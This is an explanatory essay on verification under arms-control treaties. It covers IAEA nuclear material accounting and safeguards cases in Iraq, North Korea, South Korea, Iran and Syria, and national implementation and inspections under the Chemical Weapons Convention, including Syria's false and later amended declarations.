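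Spreading the diversion among different groups of items does not help the operator much either. The manual describes a uranium plant with seven groups, where inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. In one scenario, the operator takes part of that amount from each of five groups. Depending on the group, inspectors have a 30% to 85% chance of missing the loss there, but they have only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five.

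In most real stores, unlike the one in the example, containers hold different amounts. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when the amounts vary and the operator empties as few containers as possible. If two of the 200 containers held 4 kg each, the operator could take everything from those two. An inspector choosing at random would then need to check 137 containers, not 88, for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors can reduce this problem by grouping the heavier containers separately.

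### The limit at large plants

These methods work well for a store but much less well for a large reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium. Cochran describes a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, and notes that some commercial plants are ten times larger. A commercial plant of that size separates about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Under international standards dating from the 1970s, the expected uncertainty when such a plant closes its balance is about 1%, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

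With a standard deviation of 80 kg, the two-standard-deviation limit is 160 kg. A plant that had lost nothing would report a MUF above that limit in about 2.3% of years, and a plant that had lost 8 kg would do so in about 2.9%, so the test barely distinguishes between them. The loss would have to be about 290 kg for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Inspectors cannot solve the problem by taking more samples, because repetition does not remove systematic errors from the operator's instruments or from their own.

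Cochran concludes that a state with a large declared reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. His calculation is sound on measurement error, but it covers only the accounts. Someone would still have to move the plutonium out of the plant, which seals and cameras are meant to detect.

The IAEA calls seals, cameras and similar measures containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, tanks, containers and other structures that material cannot leave unnoticed. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last inspection. The simplest seals are wire loops with a unique identity, while battery-powered ones record the time of each opening. Cameras monitor stores and transfer routes, and radiation detectors at doorways register passing nuclear material. If an inspector has measured a container's contents and its seal is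 intact, nobody needs to measure them again. Seals also stop an operator from moving material during an inspection to have it counted twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent operators from doing the same between plants.

A camera can record that a container left by a route where none should have gone, without having to distinguish 8,000 kg from 7,992 kg. However, it cannot monitor a route that inspectors do not know about, such as an extra pipe behind a wall. Inspectors therefore compare the plant with its design drawings during construction and return to check for changes. Cameras also fail and seals break by accident, so a suspicious signal does not prove that anyone took anything. To resolve it, inspectors have to measure the material again, which in a large plant brings back the original measurement uncertainty. Where material is hard to remeasure, the IAEA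 normally uses two independent devices in case one fails.

Closing the balance more often also helps, because a sudden loss is easier to detect against a smaller throughput. Under near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps running figures for the material in the plant, including estimates for what is inside pipes and tanks, and makes them available to the IAEA almost immediately. If the 1% uncertainty also applied to each week's throughput of about 154 kg, the standard deviation for a week would be 1.5 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out clearly. In practice, errors in estimating the material inside the equipment would increase that standard deviation.

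A patient operator could take the same 8 kg over a year, at about 150 g a week. Each weekly loss would be a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding up the weekly results helps somewhat, because random errors partly cancel and would leave a standard deviation of about 11 kg for the year. Systematic errors do not cancel, and if all the error were systematic, the total would be back at 80 kg. Frequent balances are therefore much better at revealing a sudden theft than a slow one, and inspectors depend more on containment and surveillance to detect slow theft.

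They also help the IAEA meet its targets for detecting a theft quickly. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium oxide into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, so an annual balance might reveal a theft long after the bomb was finished. The usual target for separated plutonium is detection within a month. Cochran objects that even this is longer than the conversion could take, and that diplomacy would take longer than either. This is a serious objection to letting some states hold large stocks of separated plutonium, and better accounting could not resolve it.

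### Why an outsider can test the account

The method works because nuclear material is conserved and measurable. Plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, stay in it or change in ways that physicists can calculate. Reactors create plutonium and consume uranium, and one isotope of plutonium loses half its mass to decay in about 14 years, but the accounts have entries for these changes. An operator that secretly removes material must either leave a gap in the books or enter a false amount. An inspector with a scale and a laboratory can look for both, because the measurements don't depend on the operator's honesty.

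The IAEA can therefore use a government's accounts without trusting the government, provided that it has access to the material, can choose which items to measure and has instruments that the operator cannot tamper with. A good national system still makes a great difference, because careful measurements reduce the uncertainty that could conceal a loss. But all these tests apply only to declared material, so a country's accounts could balance perfectly while it kept an undeclared stock of plutonium elsewhere.

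## 1991 to 2026: states that hid activities or refused access

During the 1980s Iraq built an undeclared nuclear programme. Balanced accounts cannot rule out such a programme. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. They had no routine right to examine the rest.

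### Iraq's second programme

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to inspect and remove those items. Iraq first replied that it had no weapons-usable material, although IAEA records already listed highly enriched reactor fuel at Tuwaitha. Nine days later, Iraq admitted to having some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

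Inspectors found Iraq's declared accounts fairly accurate. When the first team arrived in May 1991, Iraqi staff led it to most of the safeguarded material, including used fuel that they had buried in farmland during the bombing. But elsewhere at Tuwaitha the team found wrecked buildings stripped, records burned and debris scattered over the remaining evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an electricity supply that did not fit that purpose.

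Foreign intelligence helped explain these findings. Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team left. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic field. A second team traced them to a military camp, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days and moved the equipment. The inspectors then arrived without notice at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two of the inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred lorries carrying the equipment.

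In July, facing a deadline from the Security Council, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of the uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and Iraq had produced the rest from its own ores. It also handed over six grams of plutonium that it had produced secretly and never reported.

Iraq also planned to use material recorded in its nuclear accounts. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), its leaders ordered a crash programme in August 1990 to extract the enriched uranium from safeguarded fuel and build a bomb within six months. Two inspections a year would have left little margin for detecting the extraction in time. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The plan became known only after the official who had supervised the weapons programme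 defected in August 1995, when inspectors with exceptional powers had already been in the country for four years.

### North Korea's samples

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Its initial report a month later listed far more than the IAEA had officially known about. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes a small working reactor, two much larger ones under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was actually a reprocessing plant. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said this was all it had separated at the plant, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods in 1990.

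Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the plant. The mix of plutonium isotopes in spent fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and traces of the plutonium stay in the waste, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. The samples did not, and Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). There should have been other plutonium that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. The analyses also suggested that there had been several reprocessing operations, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

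More waste samples could have narrowed this down. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two likely waste stores that North Korea had not declared. IAEA officials had already visited one of them, which looked like a one-storey building containing military equipment. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now hid. At the other site, someone had covered the structure with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

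North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it said the sites were military and the IAEA should not have used information from a third party. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the photographs. This is a strong reply because North Korea could dismiss the photographs as American propaganda, but it had itself supplied the plutonium and waste that the IAEA sampled.

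In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, an exceptional right that negotiators had written into INFCIRC/153. North Korea rejected the request and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which only invited it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still kept inspectors away from the two sites. The following year it unloaded its reactor in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the programme but put off access to the suspected stores for at least five years. The IAEA had shown that North Korea's declaration was wrong but could not establish what a correct one would have contained.

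### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA could strengthen some of its methods under existing agreements but needed new legal rights for others. Its Board approved the model text for Additional Protocols in May 1997, and the IAEA explained the text in a 2002 booklet for governments.

An ordinary safeguards declaration covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The protocol also covers the rest of a country's nuclear work, including every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Under such a rule, Iraq would have had to describe the rest of Tuwaitha or lie about it. Inspectors can check the description of a building by going inside.

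Complementary access lets IAEA inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site and other locations where nuclear material is or may be present. The state must also open other places connected with the fuel cycle or, if it cannot, make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Inspectors use this access selectively, for instance to resolve a question about a declaration, because it is not meant to be mechanical or systematic.

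During these visits inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, which laboratories then search for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Work with nuclear material tends to leave such particles behind even after thorough cleaning, and the isotopes in them can show whether someone enriched the uranium or irradiated it in a reactor. However, a particle does not show how much material there was, and it may have arrived on used equipment from elsewhere.

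Satellite images and trade data let the IAEA check a state's declaration against evidence that the state did not produce. Under the protocol, states report their exports of specified nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm them. If an importer hides a purchase, the seller's government may still report it. This check can miss smuggled equipment, and Iraq had a large, well-funded procurement network abroad. Foreign governments may also share intelligence selectively or misread it. IAEA officials visited one North Korean site in September 1992 on suspicion that it stored nuclear waste, but it turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. Such information is therefore more useful for deciding where to take samples than as proof by itself.

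The IAEA began to weigh all the information it had about a country together, an approach it later developed into the "state-level concept". For a state with a protocol, it tries to conclude both that no declared nuclear material is missing and that there is no undeclared material. But each state decides whether to accept a protocol. By September 2002, 64 states had signed one, and only 27 were applying it. For 2001, the IAEA could draw the broader conclusion for just nine states.

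### South Korea's confession

South Korea's protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, which gave the government 180 days to submit its wider declaration. By November inspectors had learned of several undeclared experiments at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state research institute. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives the details:

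| Experiment | Date | Quantities | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium, very slightly enriched | It asked South Korea about published information |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | 2.5 kg of irradiated depleted uranium containing about 0.7 g of plutonium, with less than 40 mg in the resulting solution | Its own environmental samples |
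| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Its inspections in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium, yielding 200 mg enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% | South Korea's new declaration |

The plutonium experiment took place at a reactor under safeguards. South Korea correctly told the IAEA in July 1981 that a small fuel assembly had arrived there. Researchers irradiated the assembly, then dissolved it in April and May 1982. The inventory list of 31 May nevertheless placed it in the reactor core, and in September 1983 South Korea accounted for its absence by recording it as a discarded, unirradiated assembly.

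In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material. The agency treated the result cautiously because the technique was fairly new. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 South Korea admitted the experiment.

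The laser work took longer to emerge. South Korea twice refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted inspectors in March 2004, once the protocol was in force, but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It also still denied that the laser programme had used any nuclear material. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) reports that KAERI told the science ministry about the experiments only in late June, because it expected the protocol to make them hard to keep secret. The government informed the IAEA on 23 August, and inspectors arrived a week later.

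The amounts were tiny. Even 40 mg of plutonium is one 200,000th of a significant quantity. In its conclusion of 26 November (IAEA, 2004), the Board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but it noted the small quantities, found no sign that the experiments had continued and welcomed South Korea's co-operation. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

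Global Issues' *POLITICS: The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts this leniency with the continuing investigation of Iran, which had not enriched uranium to such high levels. The complaint is fair with respect to the duty to report, since South Korea had filed false reports and given false assurances for years, and a rival might have been treated less leniently. But the Board also had to consider what the work could lead to, and a fifth of a gram of enriched uranium from dismantled equipment posed little immediate danger.

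South Korea's national authority had failed to detect secret work. Kang and colleagues think the ministry did not know about the plutonium experiment until 2003, about two decades after it took place. The government had also been assuring the IAEA that there was nothing to find, apparently relying on what KAERI had told it. In 2004, the ministry had to supply much more detail about KAERI's work, and the scientists knew that foreign inspectors would soon be able to check their answers. After KAERI confessed, the ministry took about two months to tell the IAEA. South Korea then opened the sites, let inspectors interview scientists and submitted the missing accounting reports. The authority did begin to do its job, but it needed the prospect of outside inspection to get the truth from an institute it was supposed to supervise.

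This reading depends on the government's claim that it had not known. South Korea told the IAEA that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments, which involved some 14 scientists, and the IAEA said it would investigate further. Global Issues describes the affair as deception by the government itself. The two refused visits could reflect such deception, or a ministry protecting an institute's laser technology without knowing what the institute had done with it.

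### When the government itself refuses

If South Korea's account is true, its ministry could correct KAERI because it had authority over the institute and an interest in settling the matter. Nobody in Iraq or North Korea had both. According to Albright, the head of Iraq's secret enrichment programme was at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and North Korea's minister of atomic energy personally argued against the inspections. Because a national authority gets its powers, money and orders from its government, it can correct operators' faults but cannot act as a check on that government.

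Iran has openly refused access on the basis of a domestic law. The dispute dates back to at least 2019, when the IAEA began asking about nuclear material at undeclared locations. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. On 12 June Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

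In July Iran enacted a law suspending co-operation with the IAEA. Iran cited security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The U.S. government told the Board in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) that by September Iran had stopped supplying required design information and other reports on declared plants. Iran and the IAEA announced an agreement that month on resuming inspections, but it did not restore access to the bombed sites.

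Inspectors still had no access to those sites in November 2026. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the IAEA did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had not said what had become of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Its foreign ministry said that the country would honour the NPT while it remained a member, but that co-operation would not improve in the present circumstances.

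Iran's security concern has some basis. Attackers hit its nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and a report on where the uranium is could help them choose targets. Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was a legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). As a rule, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, but even conscientious Iranian officials have to obey that law. Whether or not the refusal is justified, it leaves the IAEA with an increasingly old verified figure for the uranium.

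In Syria, the information came after a change of government. Israel bombed a building in the eastern region of Deir ez-Zor in 2007, and the IAEA began investigating the following year. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor and found Syria in non-compliance, according to The National. Bashar al-Assad's government did not co-operate. Its declarations of chemical weapons also proved incomplete. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

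On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government told the IAEA about another site. Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material there. They confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that about 55 tonnes of it was in finished fuel rods. The IAEA had identified the reactor from outside evidence, but for years it had no account of this uranium. The Board closed the investigation on 9 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*.

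Syria's foreign minister said the country had declared the uranium voluntarily. Ynet suggests that the site could be one whose entrances Israel bombed soon after Assad fell. If so, others may already have known about the uranium, and the new government had less to gain by hiding it. The government also had little reason to protect its predecessor. The uranium remains in Syrian custody, but the IAEA has put it under safeguards and installed cameras, so inspectors can now check Syria's accounts of it.

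## 1997 to 2026: national authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemicals are harder to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors can try to trace every kilogram of plutonium, but chemical plants make and consume toxic substances by the thousand tonnes and often turn them into something else on the same site, so nobody could close a material balance for a whole chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore relies on declarations, a limited number of inspections, and national laws that punish misuse and require companies to report. Many members took decades to pass those laws, and about a third still lack at least part of them.

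### What Articles VI and VII require

Article VII applies to every member state, whether or not it has a chemical industry. Each state must prohibit and punish violations, designate a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other member states, and tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

Article VI deals with chemicals that have lawful uses. It requires each state to confine all toxic chemicals and their precursors (ingredients) to permitted purposes. For some of these chemicals, the state must also collect figures from companies, declare those figures to the OPCW and open plants to inspection. The treaty sorts this group into three lists, called schedules, and a broad remaining class of "discrete organic chemicals". The last column of the table below shows how many British organisations declared their activities in 2025, according to the Department for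 Energy Security and Net Zero.

| Class | Example | What the state declares | British organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Production, acquisition, consumption, storage and trade | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Production, processing, consumption and trade | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Production and trade | 0 |
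| Discrete organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Large-scale production | 66 |

A plant falls into the last class if it makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Many chemical weapons contain these elements, so a plant that already handles them might be easier to convert to weapons production.

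### A year at Britain's National Authority

Britain's National Authority must declare each year's activities to the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end, and in 2025 it did so on 18 March. It must also report the activities planned at plants for the coming year, at least 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 chemicals and 60 days ahead for Schedules 2 and 3. It sent these forecasts in August and September. During the year it also reported on Britain's chemical weapons defence programme, on old chemical munitions found in the country, and on how many of them the government had destroyed.

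Companies, universities and government bodies enter the figures in a secure online database. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires them to supply the information and to let OPCW inspectors in. The authority also licenses Schedule 1 chemicals, which helps keep Britain's total holdings of them below the treaty's ceiling of one tonne. In 2025 the authority notified the OPCW in advance of the year's only transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical into the country.

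The OPCW sees only part of this information. In 2025, 253 British organisations reported quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were too small to need individual declarations. The National Authority added these up and sent the OPCW national totals, so only British officials could question a particular company's figures.

OPCW inspectors can visit the larger plants but rarely do. Between 2021 and 2025 they made 16 inspections of British plants in the organic chemicals class. About 70 organisations made declarations in that class each year, so at that rate an organisation with one plant could expect a visit about once every 22 years. The OPCW made five inspections in Britain in 2025, including two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and none left unresolved issues.

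### The 2003 action plan and the 2013 criteria

Britain had its law before the Convention took effect, but most members did not. By 2003 about 60% had reported their measures to the OPCW, and about a third said their laws covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made these gaps more worrying, because a terrorist group could look for a country where making a chemical weapon was not yet a crime. In December 2001 the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states that oversees its work, declared that carrying out the Convention fully itself contributed to fighting terrorism.

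In October 2003 the Conference of the States Parties, where all members meet, adopted an action plan to speed up national legislation. The plan set a target date of November 2005 and asked each state for the full text of its laws. With the text, OPCW lawyers could check for themselves whether a statute applied to nationals abroad or gave officials power to demand data.

Progress continued after the target date, and by 2013 142 states had reported some legislation. That year members replaced the criteria for judging these laws, which they considered obsolete and ineffective, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The new criteria separate what every state needs from what only some need. A country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare needs at least seven initial measures:

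1. definitions of the treaty's main terms;
2. controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports;
3. prohibitions on the activities that the treaty bans;
4. penalties for breaking the law;
5. application of those penalties to nationals abroad;
6. a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations;
7. a National Authority.

States with weapons or declarable plants need additional measures, such as rules on company declarations and access for inspectors. The change allowed the OPCW to tailor its advice, so a small island state with no declarable plants could pass a short law without first drafting rules for them.

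The OPCW's counts show steady but slow progress:

| Measure fully in place | States in 2013 | States in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of chemical weapons | 123 | 148 |
| Reporting of trade in Schedule 3 chemicals | 98 | 134 |
| Penalties for nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Legal basis for regulations | 95 | 142 |
| All seven initial measures | 107 | 130 |

The figures for 2013 are inconsistent, though those for 2025 are not. If only 95 states had a legal basis for regulations in 2013, 107 could not have had all seven measures. The OPCW sometimes has to judge whether an unusual legal system meets a criterion, and it may have been more lenient when counting states with all seven. If so, the true increase since 2013 is larger than 23 states.

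The latest count, from March 2026, lists 131 states with all seven measures, 36 with some, and 26 that had no law or had not reported one (OPCW, 2026). At the average pace since 2013, the other 62 states would need about 32 years to complete their laws. *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025), by staff of VERTIC and an African research institute, notes that the number of states with all seven measures rose by only two in the year to July 2025. It recommends sustained legal help designed for each country.

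In July 2025, all but two of the 27 states without reported legislation had told the OPCW that they were working on a draft, though some drafts had been stuck for years. Direct persuasion may help at that stage. That month the OPCW invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague to discuss a bill that was nearly ready, and the country adopted it in September. This is only one case, and the bill might have passed anyway.

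The gaps extend to some countries with chemical industries. In July 2025, 118 states reported laws that fully ensured OPCW inspectors' access to plants, and another 12 had partial provisions. Some states with declarable plants had yet to report any of the additional measures. Inspectors in these states may depend on the plant owner's goodwill, because local officials may have no power to make the owner let them in.

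### The weakness of self-reporting

These counts rest largely on self-reporting, as the OPCW points out. Each year it asks members to complete tables about their laws. In 2025, 136 of the 193 members replied, and the OPCW generally left the others' status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation replied. The OPCW counted 192 states with a National Authority, all members except Somalia. That total included Syria, whose new government did not tell the OPCW until October 2025 that it had re-established one.

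Some governments reported less legislation in 2025 than in earlier years, and several corrected their answers when the OPCW asked why. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping. Some states say that they have no complete overview of their own laws on chemical weapons, and ministries do not always tell the National Authority when they change a rule. These errors suggest incapacity more than deceit, since a government that wanted to mislead the OPCW would be unlikely to report having less legislation than before.

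The OPCW can check some answers against the laws, because 159 states have sent it the text of at least some of their measures. Another 25 have described their measures without sending any text. Even a complete statute does not show whether anyone enforces it, and the initial measures do not include prosecutions or inspections by national officials.

National law can quickly fall behind when the treaty's lists change. In November 2019, members agreed to add new chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok family of nerve agents. Attackers had used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The change took effect for all members on 7 June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW knew of only 82 states where it was in force in national law. Twelve others were amending their laws, and the remaining 99 had either not changed theirs or not told the OPCW. Even among Western European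 states and others in their group, such as the United States and Australia, only 21 of 29 were known to have the change in force.

Part of the delay comes from the way states write their laws. Some laws refer directly to the treaty's schedules and may need no amendment when the schedules change. Other states copy the schedules into a law, a regulation or a national control list, which they then have to update. A country with an outdated list may not require a licence to make a Novichok agent or a report when someone imports one, so officials could miss the preparations for an attack. The attack itself would not necessarily be legal, because the treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people.

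### Inspections and trade records

The OPCW gathers its own evidence through industry inspections. It carried out 200 in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants outside the three schedules, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites.

The annual target was 241 inspections until the COVID-19 pandemic forced the OPCW to carry out fewer. The OPCW is returning to that level in steps, with 210 inspections planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2025). India (2025) argued that members should regard the 241 as a restoration, not an increase. Britain also supports the higher number (UK government, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, 2026).

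In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not manage even the 210, because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. The OPCW is also short of money. Members paid their contributions so late in 2025 that it had exhausted its reserve fund by October.

Most inspections do not include laboratory analysis. The OPCW planned sampling for only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2025, and one of those six took place in Britain. At the other plants, inspectors had to judge from records, equipment and what staff told them. This evidence can show that a plant lacks the equipment to make a nerve agent, but a sample is better at revealing a chemical that the records omit.

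Routine inspections are also limited to sites that a state has declared. Another member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but no state did so in the Convention's first 25 years. The OPCW's staff cannot open a case on their own initiative. When Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan in 2025 about allegations of chemical attacks in its civil war, the staff could only monitor the situation while the governments exchanged questions and answers. States declare which types of tear gas they hold for policing but do not have to accept regular inspections of their stocks, so the OPCW cannot verify that the gas stays with the police. Laboratories have found one such agent, CS, in samples from the front in Ukraine.

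As a cheaper check, the OPCW compares the figures that exporting and importing states each declare for their yearly trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, much as the IAEA matches nuclear shipments and receipts.

Two countries' figures can also differ when both report honestly. A shipment may leave one country in December and reach the other in January. Thresholds also vary. Britain has no minimum quantity for these chemicals, so its totals will exceed those of a partner that ignores small shipments. As of July 2025, 48 states had not reported having even a partial system for collecting data on trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, so an export to one of them may have no matching import record. These harmless mismatches make it harder to notice a mismatch caused by diversion.

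### The American implementing act

A national law can contain everything on the OPCW's list of initial measures and still weaken verification. The United States ratified the Convention in 1997 and passed its Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998. The act created the required criminal offenses and reporting duties but also limited what inspectors could do.

One section of the US implementing law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests, but the Convention contains no such exception. When a member requests a challenge inspection, the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, but it may not turn them away. An American refusal would therefore breach the Convention even though US law permits it.

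The act also forbids sending inspection samples to laboratories outside the United States. Under the Convention, inspectors analyse samples on site where possible but may send them to OPCW-approved laboratories, some of them in other countries. American companies had reason to worry, because a sample can reveal a valuable formula. The restriction may do little harm in a routine inspection, since inspectors can bring their own instruments and the OPCW has approved laboratories in the United States. It would matter much more if another government accused the United States of making chemical weapons, because few governments would accept a negative result that came only from laboratories in the accused country.

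Another provision exempts companies from reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in low concentrations. This spares them from reporting harmless mixtures, but it adds to the mismatches in trade data if other states set different limits.

The president's power to refuse an inspection could do damage even if no president used it, because other members could copy the clause and the United States would then find it hard to object. The OPCW's survey is poorly suited to finding such clauses. None of the seven initial measures concerns inspectors' access, and a state that reports having a law on access may not mention the exceptions.

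### Syria's declarations

Syria had a National Authority under Bashar al-Assad, and its declarations were false. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals and 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But OPCW experts found gaps and contradictions in the declaration and, from 2014, raised 26 issues with the government. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that only seven had been resolved by May 2026. The others involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

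OPCW investigators also identified Syria's armed forces as the perpetrators of several chemical attacks. In July 2020, after they attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold any office in the OPCW, according to the Oman Observer. No member had received such a sanction before. The suspension reduced Syria's influence and prestige, but it did not lead Syria to submit a correct declaration while Assad remained in power.

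After Assad's fall in December 2024, the new government gave the OPCW access to sites, documents and people. Inspectors visited 19 sites between March and November 2025. The Director-General told members this work had confirmed that Assad's government had "deliberately not declared" many important elements of its programme. The OPCW suspects that more than 100 sites may have played some part in it, besides the 26 Syria had declared.

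In August 2025, experts who had worked for Assad's National Authority told OPCW staff about storage containers and 75 gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Syria had declared neither, and the OPCW thought the cylinders might count as chemical weapons. Under the Convention, only the National Authority may officially give the OPCW information about such items. If the experts already knew about the cylinders under Assad, the National Authority employed people who knew that the declaration it was responsible for correcting was wrong.

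The cylinders also exposed weaknesses in the new government's control. The OPCW asked Syria to secure them where they were, but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, officials from the new National Authority said the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where they had been taken. The next day the Syrian authorities said someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from gas cylinders.

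Syria's army opened an investigation. The officials may have been honest but unable to control a military base, which would fit their decision to bring inspectors there. Somebody at the base may also have wanted to destroy evidence. In either case, the OPCW lost the chance to examine the cylinders intact and will find it harder to establish what they contained.

Overall, the Syrian government's co-operation produced results. In January 2026 it handed over 34 boxes with more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in the north and centre of the country. Syria submitted an amended declaration on 15 June, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026).

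The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The broadcaster DW reported that the decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus, and that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". According to the newspaper Newsday, the Council also approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared weapons and materials, including ingredients for a nerve agent, at a site north of Damascus.

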